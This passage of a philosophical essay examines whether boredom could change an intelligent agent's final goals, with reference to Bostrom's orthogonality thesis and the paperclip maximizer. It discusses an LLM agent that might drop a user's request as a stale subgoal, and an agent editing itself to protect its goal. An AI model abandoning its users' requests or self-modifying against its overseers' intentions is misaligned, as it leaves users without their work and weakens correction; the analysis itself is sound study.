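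These explanations are hard to choose between because the same change can fit more than one. *If Anyone Builds It* describes someone who thinks she loves orange juice until she tries several brands and hates them. We could say that she valued juice as a means to a delicious flavour, or that she was uncertain how much she valued it and has now found out. Someone who claims that final goals are fixed can nearly always find a deeper goal that hasn't changed, but if no possible case would count against the claim, it tells us little about people.

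How long the change lasts and what she thinks of it are evidence of whether her final goals have changed. If she enjoys playing again after a month's rest, she was bored and her final goals probably stayed the same. If she wishes she could love it again, she may still value something about it. If she never goes back and doesn't mind, it is more plausible that she has lost a final goal. The experiments on boredom last minutes or hours, so they can't provide this evidence.

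Bostrom accepts that people change their final values, sometimes willingly. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that people don't clearly separate means from ends, because the brain often seems to combine different kinds of value into a single sense that something is valuable. A person who drives to the grocery store a hundred times may become fond of the route and miss it after moving away.

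If a means can become an end in this way, perhaps boredom with a means can also weaken an end. A nurse who took the job because she cared about patients might get so tired of the paperwork that she comes to care less about the patients. This is the most plausible way for boredom to change a final goal. But the driver grew fonder of the route by repeating it, so repetition doesn't always support the objection. Also, the nurse's change would come from how human brains handle value, and a more intelligent nurse wouldn't necessarily be more prone to it.

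### Systems without a separate final goal

A trained AI might be more like the nurse than the paperclip maker. Armstrong notes that neural networks, like people, don't generally have a clear and separate utility function. A developer can define the reward used in training, but that doesn't make it the trained system's final goal. If the system has no definite final goal, arguments about how an agent would protect one may not apply to it.

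*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* considers a language-model agent that has finished evaluating a product and asks itself why it was doing so. Having concluded that a user requested it, the agent might hand over the results, or it might go on to ask why it follows users' requests. The essay argues that only some sort of tag or status distinguishes the user's goal from the subgoals the agent sets for itself. An agent that had learned to drop stale subgoals might therefore drop the user's request in the same way. It would look to the user as if the agent had tired of its final goal, but the request may never have been a final goal for the agent. A developer might be able to prevent the problem by marking more clearly which goals the agent may revise.

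Several writers argue more generally that simple goals are unlikely in practice, even if possible in principle. Goertzel proposes an "Interdependency Thesis" that different levels of intelligence tend to go with different kinds of goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate.

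*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues in more detail that an intelligent paperclip maker could exist but is unlikely to emerge from realistic training, self-modification and competition. As the agent's understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep working out what "paperclip" meant in terms of its new concepts. It would also have to keep treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that it wanted them only because of an accident of training. Rivals that valued becoming more capable for its own sake might also outcompete it.

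The essay's evidence from people suggests that goals can broaden as minds become more capable. For example, an inherited urge to explore the next valley has grown into an effort to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe. But Arbital argues that a paperclip maker doesn't need to value science for its own sake to do science well, as long as it understands how science leads to more paperclips. The essay replies that this settles how the agent would behave but not whether its goal would survive competition. It concedes that an agent with a simple goal might gain lasting control before competition could change it. One reader pointed to ants, which are enormously successful without being very intelligent.

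The essay lists results that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models keeping the exact goals of their training as their understanding of the world changes. Even if the view is right, it only weakly supports the boredom objection. On this view, successful agents will come to value intelligence itself, and an agent could pursue intelligence as single-mindedly as another pursues paperclips.

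### An agent that already values novelty

The objection works best against an agent that values novelty for its own sake. Suppose an agent values each paperclip at 1 and each new kind of object it invents at 50, and it can make 10 paperclips an hour. If inventing something takes two hours, the agent gains 50 units and gives up 20 in paperclips, so it should invent. It should go back to making paperclips only when inventions take more than five hours each.

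The agent valued both paperclips and variety from the beginning, and repetition frustrated its desire for variety. Somebody who believed that it wanted only paperclips would conclude that it had become bored and changed its goal. This mistake could matter in practice if a trained model had picked up a taste for variety that its developers hadn't noticed. But Bostrom's paperclip maker values only paperclips, so the fact that a different agent would want variety is no objection to his claim that such a paperclip maker is possible.

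### Would an agent remove its own boredom?

An agent that could edit itself might be able to delete its boredom. *If Anyone Builds It* considers this possibility for curiosity, which it describes as a rough substitute for calculating the value of information. An AI with no attachment to its curiosity might remove it once it could do the calculation directly. It could also remove its boredom if boredom were only a rule for deciding when to try something else.

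The agent would still have to consider how much computing time the calculation takes. Suppose its boredom causes mistakes that lose 5 paperclips a day, while calculating everything explicitly would take computing time worth 20 paperclips a day. In that case it should keep the boredom. If faster computers reduced the 20 to 2, it should switch to explicit calculation. Bostrom makes the related point that agents may prefer less knowledge or intelligence when acquiring or using more would take too many resources.

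If boredom threatened the agent's final goal, the need to preserve that goal would give the agent a much stronger reason to intervene. A paperclip maker that expected to tire of paperclips could delete its boredom or let boredom affect only its choice of how to make them. This is a problem for the objection, because the more foresight and control an intelligent agent has, the more easily it should be able to stop boredom from changing its goal.

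An agent that valued variety for its own sake would make the opposite choice. Suppose a pill could make the proofreader delighted to check names for the rest of her life. She might gladly take a version that lasted an afternoon, but many people in her position would refuse the permanent one because they want more from life than being happy checking a list. If she disliked being bored but still wanted a varied life, she might remove the unpleasant feeling and keep a signal that told her when to move on.

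The outcome is harder to predict for an agent whose goals conflict or have no clear order. It might remove its boredom first and be content with paperclips forever, or it might change its other goals while still bored and drop the goal of making paperclips. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that small differences in the thoughts of an AI starting to modify itself could determine which of its preferences prevail. One bored agent might therefore abandon a simple goal while another, equally intelligent agent might not.

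### Reasoning towards better values

Some people instead argue that a superintelligence would give up paperclips because it would realise they aren't worth wanting. *Superintelligence 9*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes the philosopher John Danaher's version, which he calls the motivating belief objection. It holds that some true beliefs necessarily motivate anyone who has them. If more intelligent agents have more true beliefs, a superintelligence would have to have certain goals and couldn't have others. If there are also objective moral truths that motivate in this way, it would behave morally.

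David Hume held that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, which would defeat the argument. Without relying on Hume, Bostrom replies that an agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivating beliefs, or might be excellent at planning without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even work so differently from people that it had nothing like beliefs and desires. Danaher expects a committed believer in objective moral truth to reject the first reply, since moral beliefs might be the strongest motives, but he finds the second harder to answer.

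Bostrom also uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning and prediction, which is all that "intelligence" means in the orthogonality thesis.

Boredom is no evidence that reasoning improves values. If an agent gave up paperclips because it realised they didn't matter, it would do so even if every one of them fascinated it. A bored agent might just as easily give up something that did matter, such as caring for the sick, and take up something worse. Bench and Lench give high-stakes gambling as one example of what bored people might pursue.
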